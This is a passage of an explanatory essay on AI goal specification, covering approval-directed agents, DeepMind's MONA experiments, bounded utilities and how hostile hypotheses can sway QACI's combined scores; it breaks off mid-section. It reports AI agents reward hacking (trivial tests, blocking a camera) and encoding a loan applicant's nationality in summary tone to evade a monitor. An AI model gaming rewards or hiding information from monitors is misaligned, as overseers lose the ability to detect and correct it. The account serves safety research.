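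Action scores also have to be replaced when the situation changes. If tomorrow's chance of rain is 0.2, the utilities still apply and give a score of 0.8 for leaving the umbrella, but today's action scores no longer apply. This isn't a problem for an AI that acts only once. An AI that acts all day needs new scores for every decision, so either somebody has to keep supplying them or the AI has to predict them.

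QACI partly remedies this, because the user's expression can draw on the recorded observations. She could write a rule that scores each action by its expected utility, using her three utilities and whatever chance of rain the observations support, so that the AI's evidence affects the scores. But she would then have supplied a utility function anyway, along with a method for forming beliefs and a decision theory, all combined in the action score. The format allows this without requiring it, so asking for action scores is more permissive than asking for outcome scores. However, if her rule for turning observations into probabilities is poor, the AI must still use it, even if the AI has a better one.

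Christiano thought the burden of forecasting was manageable, because U′ needs to be only as wise as the AI. If an action has a wonderful consequence that the AI can't foresee, it doesn't matter whether the reflecting person would have spotted it, because the AI couldn't have predicted her approval. He also thought that a process of reflection has to meet a much lower standard to work out the consequences of actions today than to be entrusted with the entire future.

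This reply works for an idealized process with ample time and powerful tools, but not for a person who reports scores directly, using only what she knows now. For her, the biggest drawback of scoring actions is probably having to forecast their outcomes. Any AI worth consulting will know things that she doesn't, and her scores won't reflect them.

### Approval-directed agents

Christiano's best-known version of action scoring dates from 2014. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly an overseer called Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. If Arthur could assign probabilities to sentences in ordinary language, he would only need to estimate what score from 0 to 1 Hugh would give each action if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

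Such an agent acts only on ideas that look good to both of them, so the weaker of the two sets the limit. If Arthur plays chess, he plays the moves that Hugh would think good, which may not be the best moves. Christiano gave several reasons why this is less restrictive than it sounds:

- Hugh's ratings are hypothetical. He can spend the day on the beach while many agents consult predictions of what he would say.
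- The hypothetical Hugh can have assistants, powerful computers and far more time than any real decision would justify.
- He can rate small internal steps, such as which line of play to examine next, instead of the final move. An agent that makes billions of well-judged small decisions could play much better than Hugh does.
- Arthur can help Hugh become a better overseer, or oversee a more capable successor himself.

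Christiano also expected mistakes in scoring actions to do less damage than mistakes in scoring outcomes. If Hugh felt apathetic and rated everything superficially, Arthur would act half-heartedly and someone would soon notice. But an AI with a slightly wrong goal for the world has a motive to hide the error. Christiano later grouped this proposal, in Arbital's *Act based agents*, with others that rely on what users want in the short term. He wrote that even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to guess that they wouldn't approve of an action that kills them.

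The bridge example in the 2014 essay shows that Hugh has to choose his ratings carefully. Arthur believes that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing if he drives across it, and that Hugh knows whether it will. Suppose Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. Arthur then expects a rating of 0.99 for driving and 0.01 for staying put, so he drives despite the 1% chance of disaster.

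Hugh can prevent this by making his ratings reflect how bad each outcome is. Suppose he gives 0 to driving off a collapsing bridge and 0.995 to needless caution at a safe one. Driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, but staying put has one of 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.995, so Arthur stays where he is. With a 1% risk, any penalty for caution smaller than about 0.0101 gives this result. Alternatively, Hugh can judge the decision by what Arthur knew at the time, and rate driving highly only if Arthur had good reason to think the bridge was safe. Christiano suggested doing both. A scorer who knows more than the agent can mislead it by simply marking the right answer, and both methods of avoiding this require her to have some idea of what the agent is uncertain about.

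### Is an approval-directed agent still pursuing a goal?

In *Possibility of act-based agents*, Rice collects doubts about whether scoring actions is really distinct from scoring outcomes. An approval-directed agent still takes the action with the highest score. Its defenders may answer that it won't maximise recklessly, because the overseer would disapprove. Critics reply that nobody has written down the mathematics the agent would use instead, so it may revert to ordinary maximisation, with the same problems.

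The critics are right that any action score can be rewritten as a utility function over histories, as the construction above showed. No formal test will therefore separate agents that score actions from agents that score outcomes, and the difference must lie in what the score rewards. An AI that scores outcomes has a reason to acquire power whenever power would help bring about the outcomes it scores highly, even if nobody anticipated it. Arthur acquires power only if Hugh would rate that particular step highly.

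How much this protects Hugh depends on how he rates actions. Christiano advises rating an action more highly when one expects it to have better consequences. If Hugh does this, Arthur will pursue the good consequences Hugh can foresee, much as a goal-directed agent would. A goal-directed agent would also pursue consequences Hugh can't foresee, but Arthur has no reason to. This is a real gain in safety, but Hugh loses the benefit of good plans he can't understand.

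Arthur's own thinking could also reintroduce a goal. He may run calculations because they help him predict Hugh's ratings, which is goal-directed behaviour inside a system designed to avoid it. Christiano proposed that Hugh's approval should govern these internal steps too. An agent that maximises only the final rating might look for actions that Hugh overrates because he doesn't understand them. Requiring approval for each step of the search would leave the agent no approved reason to look for them. Approval can't govern the lowest-level steps, since checking for approval itself involves moving data between registers, and at that level a program just executes its next instruction. Christiano thought the most important open question was whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent agent without goal-directed parts.

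Byrnes (2026), in *act based approval directed agents for ida skeptics*, returns to the idea but rejects the training methods Christiano proposed for it. He starts from a parallel that the researcher Abram Demski drew in 2018. An agent that tries to maximise the output of its utility function will edit the function to return a high number, but if it judges plans by its current function, the plan to edit it scores badly. Similarly, an agent that wants a high rating from a person may deceive or brainwash him, but if the person as he is now judges the plans, he will reject the plan to brainwash him.

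Even one person going about his day considers several plans a second, so an AI might need billions or trillions of evaluations, more than any human could supply. The AI would have to use a learned imitation of the overseer, and the imitation's evaluations could differ from the overseer's own. The imitation is also limited to the overseer's knowledge. Byrnes imagines an AI that, while inventing nanotechnology, considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The overseer has no idea what these are, so an imitation of him can't be used to judge whether the plan is good.

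Byrnes thinks human pride may be a working example of the same arrangement. Someone who admires an honest person and prides himself on his own honesty won't usually try to win that person's approval with a clever lie. The idea repels him as soon as he has it, because he imagines the person he admires judging it. The comparison suggests that the arrangement is compatible with real intelligence, but it doesn't show how to build it, and Byrnes says he doesn't know whether it leads to a safe design. A commenter pointed out that imagined approval has no feedback loop to correct it if it drifts away from what is good.

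### MONA: approval in place of later reward

Google DeepMind has tested a related idea on small AI systems. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding what it does, which can lead to *reward hacking*, where the agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) changes how reinforcement learning assigns credit, to address hacks that need several steps, where no single step earns the reward alone.

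In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes the agent towards actions that maximise

reward now + expected sum of later rewards

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) drops the later rewards and adds an overseer's opinion:

reward now + approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. David Lindner, a co-author of the paper, said on the podcast AXRP (2025) that the immediate reward is mostly based on outcomes, so it will often be zero for an intermediate step. The overseer uses the approval to score that step's long-term effects. The agent therefore looks only one step ahead, and the overseer has to supply any longer foresight. This method trains an agent under Arthur's arrangement, and the paper cites Christiano's essay as a forerunner.

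Farquhar and colleagues tried it in three environments, each built to make cheating tempting.

Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but not for how well they covered the problem. The code earned a score from 0 to 1 for passing Gemini's own tests. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests, which bad code could pass. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but did better on tests it had never seen. Both methods used the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether success at coding also reinforced how Gemini had written the tests.

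**Loan applications.** The agent rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, the right decision matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and matched nationality every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained agent avoided the penalty and still scored higher than it could have without using nationality, because it had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. One applicant earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, the agent described her finances favourably. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it stressed how little disposable income she had left. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality hardly affected its decisions.

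The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce hidden messages, but not that the monitor's penalty caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent earned more for mentioning nationality, and the ordinarily trained agent still concealed it. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

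In Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but if the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both. Suppose the honest solution of pushing in one box takes 10 steps and the hack takes 25. The honest solution earns 0.90 and the hack earns 1.75, so an agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera. A one-step agent gets no immediate reward for moving a box towards the camera, and an overseer who wants one box in the hole won't approve of the move. The researchers also added noise to the approval. With noisier approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, some planning horizon gave good performance without cheating.

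In the loan task, the researchers changed the source of approval by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary and using the result as the approval. Although the agent's own later reward still had no influence on its first step, the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, because the frozen copy responded to the tone and made decisions that scored well. Approval protects against such hacks when it is based on whether a step looks sensible to the overseer, but if it is based on what the step actually leads to, the agent can exploit the outcome measure again.

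The paper orders the ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help *her* finish the task. In a slightly less restrictive version, she judges how useful the action is if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next. She might leave the judgement to a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, but traders could notice the hidden nationality, predict a high reward, and raise the approval without telling her why. Further along the range, she simulates the rest of the task. At the far end, she runs it in reality and reports the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Better forecasts usually improve performance, but they also give the agent more room for strategies the overseer doesn't understand.

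The lost performance matters. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as move 37, that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have found such a move difficult or impossible to learn, since no overseer would have approved of it beforehand. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the coding task, an agent could still write code that recognises the expected test cases and returns the stored answers. It could also try to mislead the overseer about the step she is rating. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for future systems whose cheating people can't detect. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought monitoring would catch most cheating at that stage.

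In all three environments the researchers knew what good behaviour looked like, and in Camera Dropbox they computed the approval from a policy that already behaved well. A real overseer would need another source of approval. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the exact approval with a learned one. He trained one model to predict whether an action belongs to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belongs to the hack, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

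| Camera Dropbox | Cheats | Behaves as intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training (original data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval (original data) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

With learned approval, the agent never cheated, but it also rarely pushed even one box into the hole. Heath attributes the gap to too little training, which is plausible, since his runs lasted at most 3,072 steps and the original ones about a million. But the short runs also make the zero in the last row weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely pushes in one box is unlikely to have learned the longer trick of blocking the camera and pushing in two.

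## Why keep the scores between 0 and 1?

QACI assumes that the AI has finitely many actions to choose from. Keeping their scores between 0 and 1 therefore loses no generality, because one can always rescale a finite list to fit. For example, raw scores of 0.4, 1.2 and 3.0 become 0, 0.31 and 1.

Clamping the same three scores gives 0.4, 1 and 1, which ties the second action with the much better third. Clamping does have the practical advantage of working on each score separately. Rescaling a list requires knowing its highest and lowest scores, and nobody can look through 10^48 commands to find them. The person would do better to choose a rule whose results always lie between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a command achieves some stated aim.

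The limit matters more when an action can have infinitely many outcomes with ever larger utilities. Even a single action may then have no finite expected utility, so there is no number to rescale.

### The St Petersburg gamble

Mathematicians have argued about the standard example since the eighteenth century. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if this happens on the first flip, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on, with the prize doubling each time. If every dollar is worth the same to the player, the expected utility is

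1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum has no limit, so the player should pay any amount for a ticket, even though the chance of winning more than $100 is only 1 in 64.

With a bounded utility function, the sum is finite. Suppose that winning x dollars has utility 1 − 1/x, which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. The expected utility of the gamble is then

1/2 × (1 − 1/2) + 1/4 × (1 − 1/4) + 1/8 × (1 − 1/8) + … = 2/3

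A guaranteed $3 also has a utility of 2/3, so the player should pay up to $3. Clamping works too. If each dollar counts equally up to $1,048,576 (2^20) and further dollars count for nothing, the ticket is worth $21. Raising the ceiling to about $1.1 trillion (2^40) raises the ticket's value to only $41.

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) describes Lin, who values every dollar equally and owns a St Petersburg ticket. She values the ticket above any finite sum, but she can't value it at infinity, because it always pays a finite amount and so is worse than a prize worth more than every finite sum. A stranger offers her $100 plus his own ticket, which depends on a different coin, in exchange for hers. Lin spends $50 on the trip to meet him. At his door she learns that his coin first landed heads on the fourth flip, so his ticket is worth $16 and his whole offer is worth $116. She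 still values her own ticket at more than that, so she goes home without trading and has lost $50.

She would have done the same whatever his coin had shown, because every possible result is finite. She did what she preferred at each step, yet she was certain to end up $50 worse off than if she had stayed at home.

Unbounded utilities also make it impossible to treat gambles with identical odds alike. Let X be the prize from one St Petersburg ticket, and suppose two more tickets, Y and Z, depend on X and one extra coin flip. Y pays $2 if the coin lands heads and twice X if it lands tails, and Z does the reverse. Y and Z each have a 1/2 chance of paying $2, a 1/4 chance of paying $4, and so on, just like X. But Y and Z together always pay exactly $2 more than two copies of X, so someone who is indifferent between all three tickets is ignoring a certain gain of $2. *When coherent preferences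 may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane) proves a general result of this kind, which conflicts with the usual practice of describing an option only by the probabilities of its outcomes.

### Pascal's mugging

Unbounded utilities cause trouble even if nobody ever offers a St Petersburg ticket, because the problem also arises when every gamble has finitely many outcomes. In what philosophers call Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. Suppose the wallet is worth 10 units of utility and you think there is one chance in 10^15 that he will keep his promise. If he promises 10^17 units, you lose 10 units by handing over the wallet but gain 100 in expectation. If you trust him less, he can promise more. To resist him, you would have to lower your probability at least as fast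 as he raises the reward, and he can multiply the reward by a thousand by adding three zeros.

On a scale from 0 to 1, no reward can be worth more than 1. If losing the wallet lowers your score by 0.000001, you should refuse the mugger whenever the chance that he is honest is below one in a million, whatever he promises. But this protection is weaker when ordinary things take up less of the scale. Suppose the scale also has to cover the future of whole galaxies, and the wallet is worth only 10^−18. Then a one in 10^15 chance that the mugger is honest is enough for him to succeed, if he can promise something near the top of the scale.

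### Which axioms force a bound?

The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms don't require bounded scores if we apply them only to lotteries with finitely many outcomes. The expected utility of such a lottery is an average of finitely many finite numbers, so it is always finite and we can use it to rank all these lotteries, even if the available prizes have no upper limit. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* makes this point, and gives the name "extended von Neumann-Morgenstern hypothesis" to the further claim that a rational agent should also maximise expected utility over infinite lotteries. The theorem doesn't prove that claim.

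The continuity axiom causes a conflict once infinite lotteries are allowed. Lin prefers $10 to nothing and a St Petersburg ticket to $10, so continuity requires some mixture of the ticket and nothing to be exactly as good as $10. No such mixture exists, because any positive chance of the ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, and a zero chance is worth nothing.

Savage's 1954 system requires bounded utilities for a different reason. His axioms require the agent to rank every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world, including St Petersburg gambles. Under one axiom, roughly, an option that is at least as good as every possible outcome of a second option is at least as good as the second option itself. A St Petersburg ticket is better than any finite sum, so it is better than every possible prize from an improved ticket that always pays $1 more. By the axiom, the original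 ticket must be at least as good as the improved one. But the improved ticket must be better because it pays more whatever happens, so only an agent with bounded utilities can satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

One can avoid this by weakening the axioms. *Utility need not be bounded* revises Savage's system to allow unbounded utilities and some well-behaved infinite games. The revision is modeled on integration in calculus, where some functions have no integral. The agent would likewise have to accept that some gambles have no value.

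### A contradiction without utilities

These arguments might seem to depend on particular axioms for expected utility. Christiano (2022), in *impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, gives a short proof that assumes much less. It requires only that someone can say which of two lotteries is better, and it doesn't even assume that she can compare every pair. Her preferences can't have all three of these properties:

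- Antisymmetry: she never thinks both that A is better than B and that B is better than A.
- Unbounded utilities: starting from some baseline X0, there is an endless sequence of outcomes X1, X2, X4, X8 and so on, each more than twice as good as the one before. So a half chance of X2, with X0 otherwise, is better than X1 for certain.
- Dominance: if you replace every part of a mixture, even an infinite one, with something better, the whole mixture gets better.

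Consider a lottery that gives X0 with probability 1/2, X1 with probability 1/4, X2 with probability 1/8, and so on. Now replace each part with something better:

| Part of the lottery | Probability | Better replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X0 | 1/2 | half X0, half X1 |
| X1 | 1/4 | half X0, half X2 |
| X2 | 1/8 | half X0, half X4 |
| X4 | 1/16 | half X0, half X8 |
| … | … | … |

In the new lottery, X1 has probability half of 1/2, which is 1/4. X2 has probability half of 1/4, which is 1/8, and so on down the table. X0 has probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. The new lottery is therefore the one we started with, so by dominance it is better than itself, which antisymmetry forbids.

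The conflict gets worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Suppose a lottery has prizes of +1, −3, +9, −27, +81 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. If you pair the first prize with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, each pair has a negative expected value, so the lottery seems worse than nothing. If you leave the first prize alone and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, every group has a positive expected value, so the lottery seems better than nothing. Avoiding this contradiction requires giving up even the principle that a mixture of improvements over some fixed outcome is never worse than that outcome.

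The proof rearranges only probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1, so their order doesn't matter. This answers one commenter's objection that rearranging an infinite series is safe only if the series converges. A better objection is that nobody has to face every infinite lottery mathematicians can describe. Unbounded utilities cause no contradiction if extremely good and bad outcomes are unlikely enough for every expected utility to stay finite.

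This condition is hard to meet for an agent that gives more probability to simpler hypotheses. A short computer program can pick a huge target at random and then search for an outcome at least that good, which amounts to running a St Petersburg gamble. Because the program is short, the agent can't give it a negligible probability. The commenter who described this construction thought it restricts such agents to bounded utilities, at least if their utility functions are computable. Alternatively, there may be only finitely many possible outcomes, because a finite region of space and time can hold only so much information. Utilities would then be bounded and the contradiction would disappear, but the bound could still be high enough for a mugger to exploit.

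Christiano thought the easiest response was to give up unbounded utilities, but he admitted that we may not be able to, because whether our utilities are bounded depends on what we want. Someone who values each additional happy life as much as the last can't change that just because it leads to a contradiction. He suggested that such a person give up using probabilities to represent uncertainty instead. Another commenter doubted that people who say they have unbounded utilities actually make decisions that way.

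Russell and Isaacs defend a principle much like dominance, but they conclude that a bound is sufficient, not necessary, to avoid Lin's troubles. Their example is Maggie, who thinks a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park. She takes any increase in the chance of the aquarium, however small, and considers the park only to break ties. No ordinary utility function can represent her preferences, since no finite number is infinitely larger than another positive number. Yet she avoids the contradiction, because the principle rules out only an endless sequence of options that each at least double the value of the one before. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, represents preferences like hers with sequences of bounded numbers, compared in the same way as words in alphabetical order. These results support some kind of limit, but they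 don't show that one number between 0 and 1 can capture everything a person cares about.

### What a bound costs

Near the top of a bounded scale, enormous further gains count for almost nothing. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to avoid this without accepting something equally strange. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years, but only with probability 0.999, and then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999². He keeps making offers, multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999 each time.

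The table compares someone who values every extra year equally with someone whose utility for y extra years is y/(y + 50), a bounded function chosen for illustration.

| Trades accepted | Years | Probability | Expected years | Expected bounded utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 997 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.995 | 99,501 | 0.9945 |
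| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.994 | 994,015 | 0.9940 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 2 × 10^−22 | about 2 × 10^49,978 | about 2 × 10^−22 |

The person who values every year equally accepts all 50,000 trades and almost certainly dies that night, while the person with bounded utility stops after five. She turns down the ticket for a million years because it is about 0.1% less likely to work than the one for 100,000 years, and she would still refuse if the devil offered a billion years instead.

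Beckstead and Thomas call these two attitudes reckless and timid. A theory is *reckless* if, for any certain prize and any positive probability, however small, some larger finite prize is worth the gamble. It is *timid* if, however strictly one defines "slight", there are cases where no increase in the prize makes up for a slight drop in probability. Any theory that is neither must sometimes imply that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C. Otherwise, a series of slight drops in probability, each outweighed by a larger prize, would add up to a reckless gamble. An expected-utility theory is timid exactly when the utility of finite prizes has an upper bound.

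Timidity can lead to odd choices even when the probabilities aren't small. Suppose 10^10 happy years would bring someone very close to her bound. She must choose between two gambles on a fair coin. Option A gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Option B gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 happy years would bring her close enough to the bound, she should choose A, because the extra second of misery matters more to her than multiplying the happy years by 10^70.

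A scale from 0 to 1 also has a floor, which Beckstead and Thomas find even harder to accept than a ceiling. Further years of misery don't seem to matter less just because there have already been many. Someone close to the floor would accept a coin toss that could increase her years of misery from 10^10 to 10^80, if the other outcome gave her one more second of happiness.

A bounded scale can still favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was good too. A conspiracy theory says that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide a terrible past. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are accurate. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the records are accurate, the world's utility is already so near the upper bound that helping everyone adds almost nothing.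 If they are false, utility has more room to rise, so the second policy can have the higher expected utility even though it will almost certainly help no one.

Ignoring small probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. If the cut-off is 0.00001, someone may still give up any certain prize for a 0.000011 chance of a sufficiently large one, which is hardly less reckless than accepting a 0.00001 chance. Close to the cut-off, a tiny difference in probability matters more than any difference in the prize. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) argues instead that decision theory is a tool that fails when values are huge, and that people can set it aside without being irrational. A person can do that when offered such a gamble, but an AI that always maximises expected score has no other way to decide unless its designers provide one.

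### Should tiny chances of vast value decide?

Some philosophers accept the reckless conclusion. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson imagines a donor choosing between two charities for a $2,000 donation. One would certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other studies whether positronium, a form of matter that should be common in the far future, could support computers that run blissful minds forever. The chance that the donation makes the difference might be one in 10^100. If value has no upper limit, the speculative research can still be the better choice. Wilkinson uses "fanaticism" for roughly what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, and he argues that rejecting it leads to worse problems.

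He gives little weight to the intuition that the conclusion is absurd, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Similar errors might explain why we want to dismiss a chance of one in 10^100, but these studies are only weak evidence for that because 1% is so much larger.

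His positive arguments concern consistency. Suppose that each good life adds the same amount of value, and that a donor can either save one life for certain or have a 90% chance of saving two. Wilkinson doesn't say which is better, but he thinks the answer shouldn't change if we multiply all the numbers of lives by 1,000. With a bounded utility function, it can change. Using y/(y + 50) again, with y now the total number of good lives, one life for certain scores 0.020 and the 90% chance of two scores 0.035, so the donor should gamble. But 1,000 lives for certain score 0.95 and a 90% chance of 2,000 scores 0.88, so she should save the 1,000 for certain.

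Events that nobody can affect can also change the answer. If 100,000 good lives already existed in ancient Egypt, the function has to count those too. Saving 1,000 more for certain then adds about 0.0000049, and a 90% chance of saving 2,000 adds about 0.0000088, so the donor should gamble again. This is Wilkinson's version of the Egyptology objection, an older argument against theories on which the value of creating a person depends on how well ancient Egyptians lived.

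One could try to avoid this by requiring that a known amount of past value never affects the ranking. Wilkinson shows that uncertainty about the past then leads to an inconsistency for anyone who rejects fanaticism. If the value of the Indus Valley civilisation is uncertain, with a high enough chance of extreme values, a risky option can become better than a safe one. Yet the donor knows that if she studied the civilisation long enough to learn its true value, she would no longer think the risky option better, whatever she found. Bounded expected utility avoids this inconsistency, but only because it lets known facts about the past affect the choice.

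Philosophers still disagree about these arguments. Russell and Zachary Goodsell have criticised the argument from ancient Egypt, and Wilkinson defends it in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Anyone who accepts fanaticism must either accept something like Lin's wasted journey or refuse to assign values to some gambles. The drawbacks of a bound seem more acceptable in a goal for an AI. They arise mostly in worlds that are already extremely good or extremely bad, whereas a reckless AI might neglect ordinary goods in any world where it could imagine a larger prize. This is a reason to choose a bounded goal, but it doesn't show that value itself has a limit.

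### Bounding utilities and bounding action scores

Bounding the action scores doesn't bound the utilities behind them. Suppose an AI can stop after any number of the devil's trades from 0 to 50,000, which gives it 50,001 actions. A person who values every year equally could score each action by dividing its expected years by those of the last deal. The last deal scores 1, the deal before it scores about 0.1, and refusing every trade scores about 5 × 10^−49,979. Every score lies between 0 and 1, but the AI still takes the reckless option. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers that small to 0, so most of the 50,001 actions would tie at 0.

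The theorems about St Petersburg gambles and the objections to timidity concern the numbers that someone averages by probability, which in an ordinary decision are the utilities of outcomes. An action score is the result of that averaging, or a substitute for it, so the person who supplies it can decide how to treat tiny chances of vast value. She could even score an action that offers a St Petersburg ticket. If there are finitely many actions and she can rank them, she can give them numbers between 0 and 1 in the right order, though these will no longer be expected utilities. With infinitely many actions, she could turn each non-negative score s into s/(1 + s), which keeps the order but changes the relative sizes of the gaps. There might then be no best action, since the scores 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on have no maximum.

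The arguments apply directly to action scores when the AI doesn't know the scores and has to average over its guesses, as in QACI. The scores then work like utilities in an ordinary gamble. Without a bound, a guess with a probability of 10^−50 could determine the choice if it gave one action a score of 10^100, much like the mugger's promises. With scores between 0 and 1, a guess can change an action's expected score by at most the guess's probability, which here is 10^−50. The same limit applies even if the guess is correct and the stakes really are that high.

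## What does the bound do when several sets of scores are combined?

QACI always produces more than one scoring function, because its search for the user's question finds many places that fit to some degree. One hypothesis about the location picks out the right computer in our universe. Another extracts the same data in a convoluted way, or from a universe where something other than the user writes the reply. Every hypothesis can contribute a scoring function, but the AI needs a single list of scores to choose an action. More computing power wouldn't reduce these functions to one, because the definition includes all of them even if the AI can compute each one exactly.

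The simplest rule that Leake and Persson consider is a weighted average:

S(a) = Σ w(u) × u(a), summed over all scoring functions u

Here w(u) is the total weight of the hypotheses that lead to u. Simpler hypotheses get more weight, and so do those in which the search finds the question easily. The weights would usually add up to much less than 1, which shrinks all the combined scores by the same factor without changing their order. The examples below therefore use weights that add up to 1.

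Leake distinguishes naive mistakes from adversarial ones. In a naive mistake, the search picks out data that arose by chance, and the resulting scores favour no particular action. Many such mistakes should roughly cancel out, and she hopes the signal from the real user will outweigh the remaining noise. In an adversarial mistake, an AI, on Earth or elsewhere, plants a reply for the search to find. Planted scores can all favour the same action, so averaging doesn't cancel them.

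### How far can bad hypotheses move the average?

Suppose hypotheses with 99% of the weight assign a score of 0.8 to action A and 0.3 to action B. Hypotheses with the remaining 1% assign 0 to A and one million to B.

| | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good hypotheses (99%) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Bad hypotheses (1%) | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Average without clamping | 0.792 | 10,000.297 |
| Average with clamping | 0.792 | 0.307 |

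Without clamping, the 1% decide the outcome. Clamping reduces their million to 1, which adds only 0.01 to B's average, so A wins easily. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* clamps each result before multiplying it by the hypothesis's weight. If the multiplication came first, the million would shrink to 10,000 and then clamp to 1, and B would win with 1.297. The 2023 version rejects out-of-range functions, which leaves A with 0.792 and B with 0.297. A hostile AI that knew this rule would score B 1 to avoid rejection.

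The bound gives a general limit. Let m be the total weight of the bad hypotheses, and let d be the amount by which the good ones prefer A to B on average. The good hypotheses contribute (1 − m) × d in A's favour. The bad ones can contribute at most m in B's favour, by scoring B 1 and A 0. So A is sure to win if

(1 − m) × d > m, or equivalently d > m/(1 − m)

Bad hypotheses can therefore reverse only preferences smaller than m/(1 − m), apart from exact ties.

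| Weight of the bad hypotheses | Largest preference they can reverse |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | about 0.01 |
| 10% | about 0.11 |
| 25% | about 0.33 |
| 50% or more | any |

The same reasoning covers any number of actions. If bad hypotheses have total weight m, the action the AI picks scores at most m/(1 − m) below the best one on the good hypotheses' scale. When m is 1%, that gap is about 0.01, which is reassuring if a difference of that size is trivial. But on a scale that has to cover catastrophes, an ordinary preference may be a difference of only one in ten million, and bad hypotheses with that much weight could reverse it. With 10^48 commands to choose from, a great many may also score within 0.01 of the best, and hostile hypotheses with 1% of the weight could determine which of those the AI picks.

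The bound also doesn't keep m small. According to the earlier sketch, hostile intelligences could occupy most of the simple places where the search finds a coherent answer. Leake also worries that an alien AI might forge any block of data the designers could choose by using parallel worlds, if quantum physics implies that many exist. If hostile hypotheses held half the weight, they could reverse any preference, however strong.

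### Exaggeration within the bound

Scores within the interval can still be misleading when they are combined. Suppose three people have equal weight. Two of them score A at 0.55 and B at 0.45, and the third scores A at 0 and B at 1. A averages 0.367 and B averages 0.633, so B wins although two of the three people prefer A.

B may be the better choice, since the third person might suffer terribly under A while the other two barely care. But someone with only a mild preference for B could get the same result by exaggerating. Adding 0.1 to an action's score always raises its average by the same amount, so a person who wants B to beat A does best to score B at 1 and A at 0. If the other two do the reverse, A wins by 0.667 to 0.333. Once everyone does this, the scores show only which action each person prefers, not how strongly.

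A QACI user has a reason to exaggerate her scores if she expects some hypotheses to be hostile, even though the good hypotheses all describe the same person. If she scores A 0.55 and B 0.45, hostile hypotheses can make B win with only about 9% of the weight. If she scores them 1 and 0, that takes half the weight. But extreme scores discard information that an uncertain AI needs, as Hugh's all-or-nothing ratings did in Christiano's bridge example.

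No voting rule removes the temptation entirely. Barbera, Berga and Moreno (2017) recall a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s. With more than two options and no restriction on people's preferences, every non-trivial rule sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting. (A rule that always obeys one voter is trivial in this sense.)

### Vote budgets and bargaining

Leake suggests several remedies but gives no formulas for the first three, so the numbers here are only illustrations.

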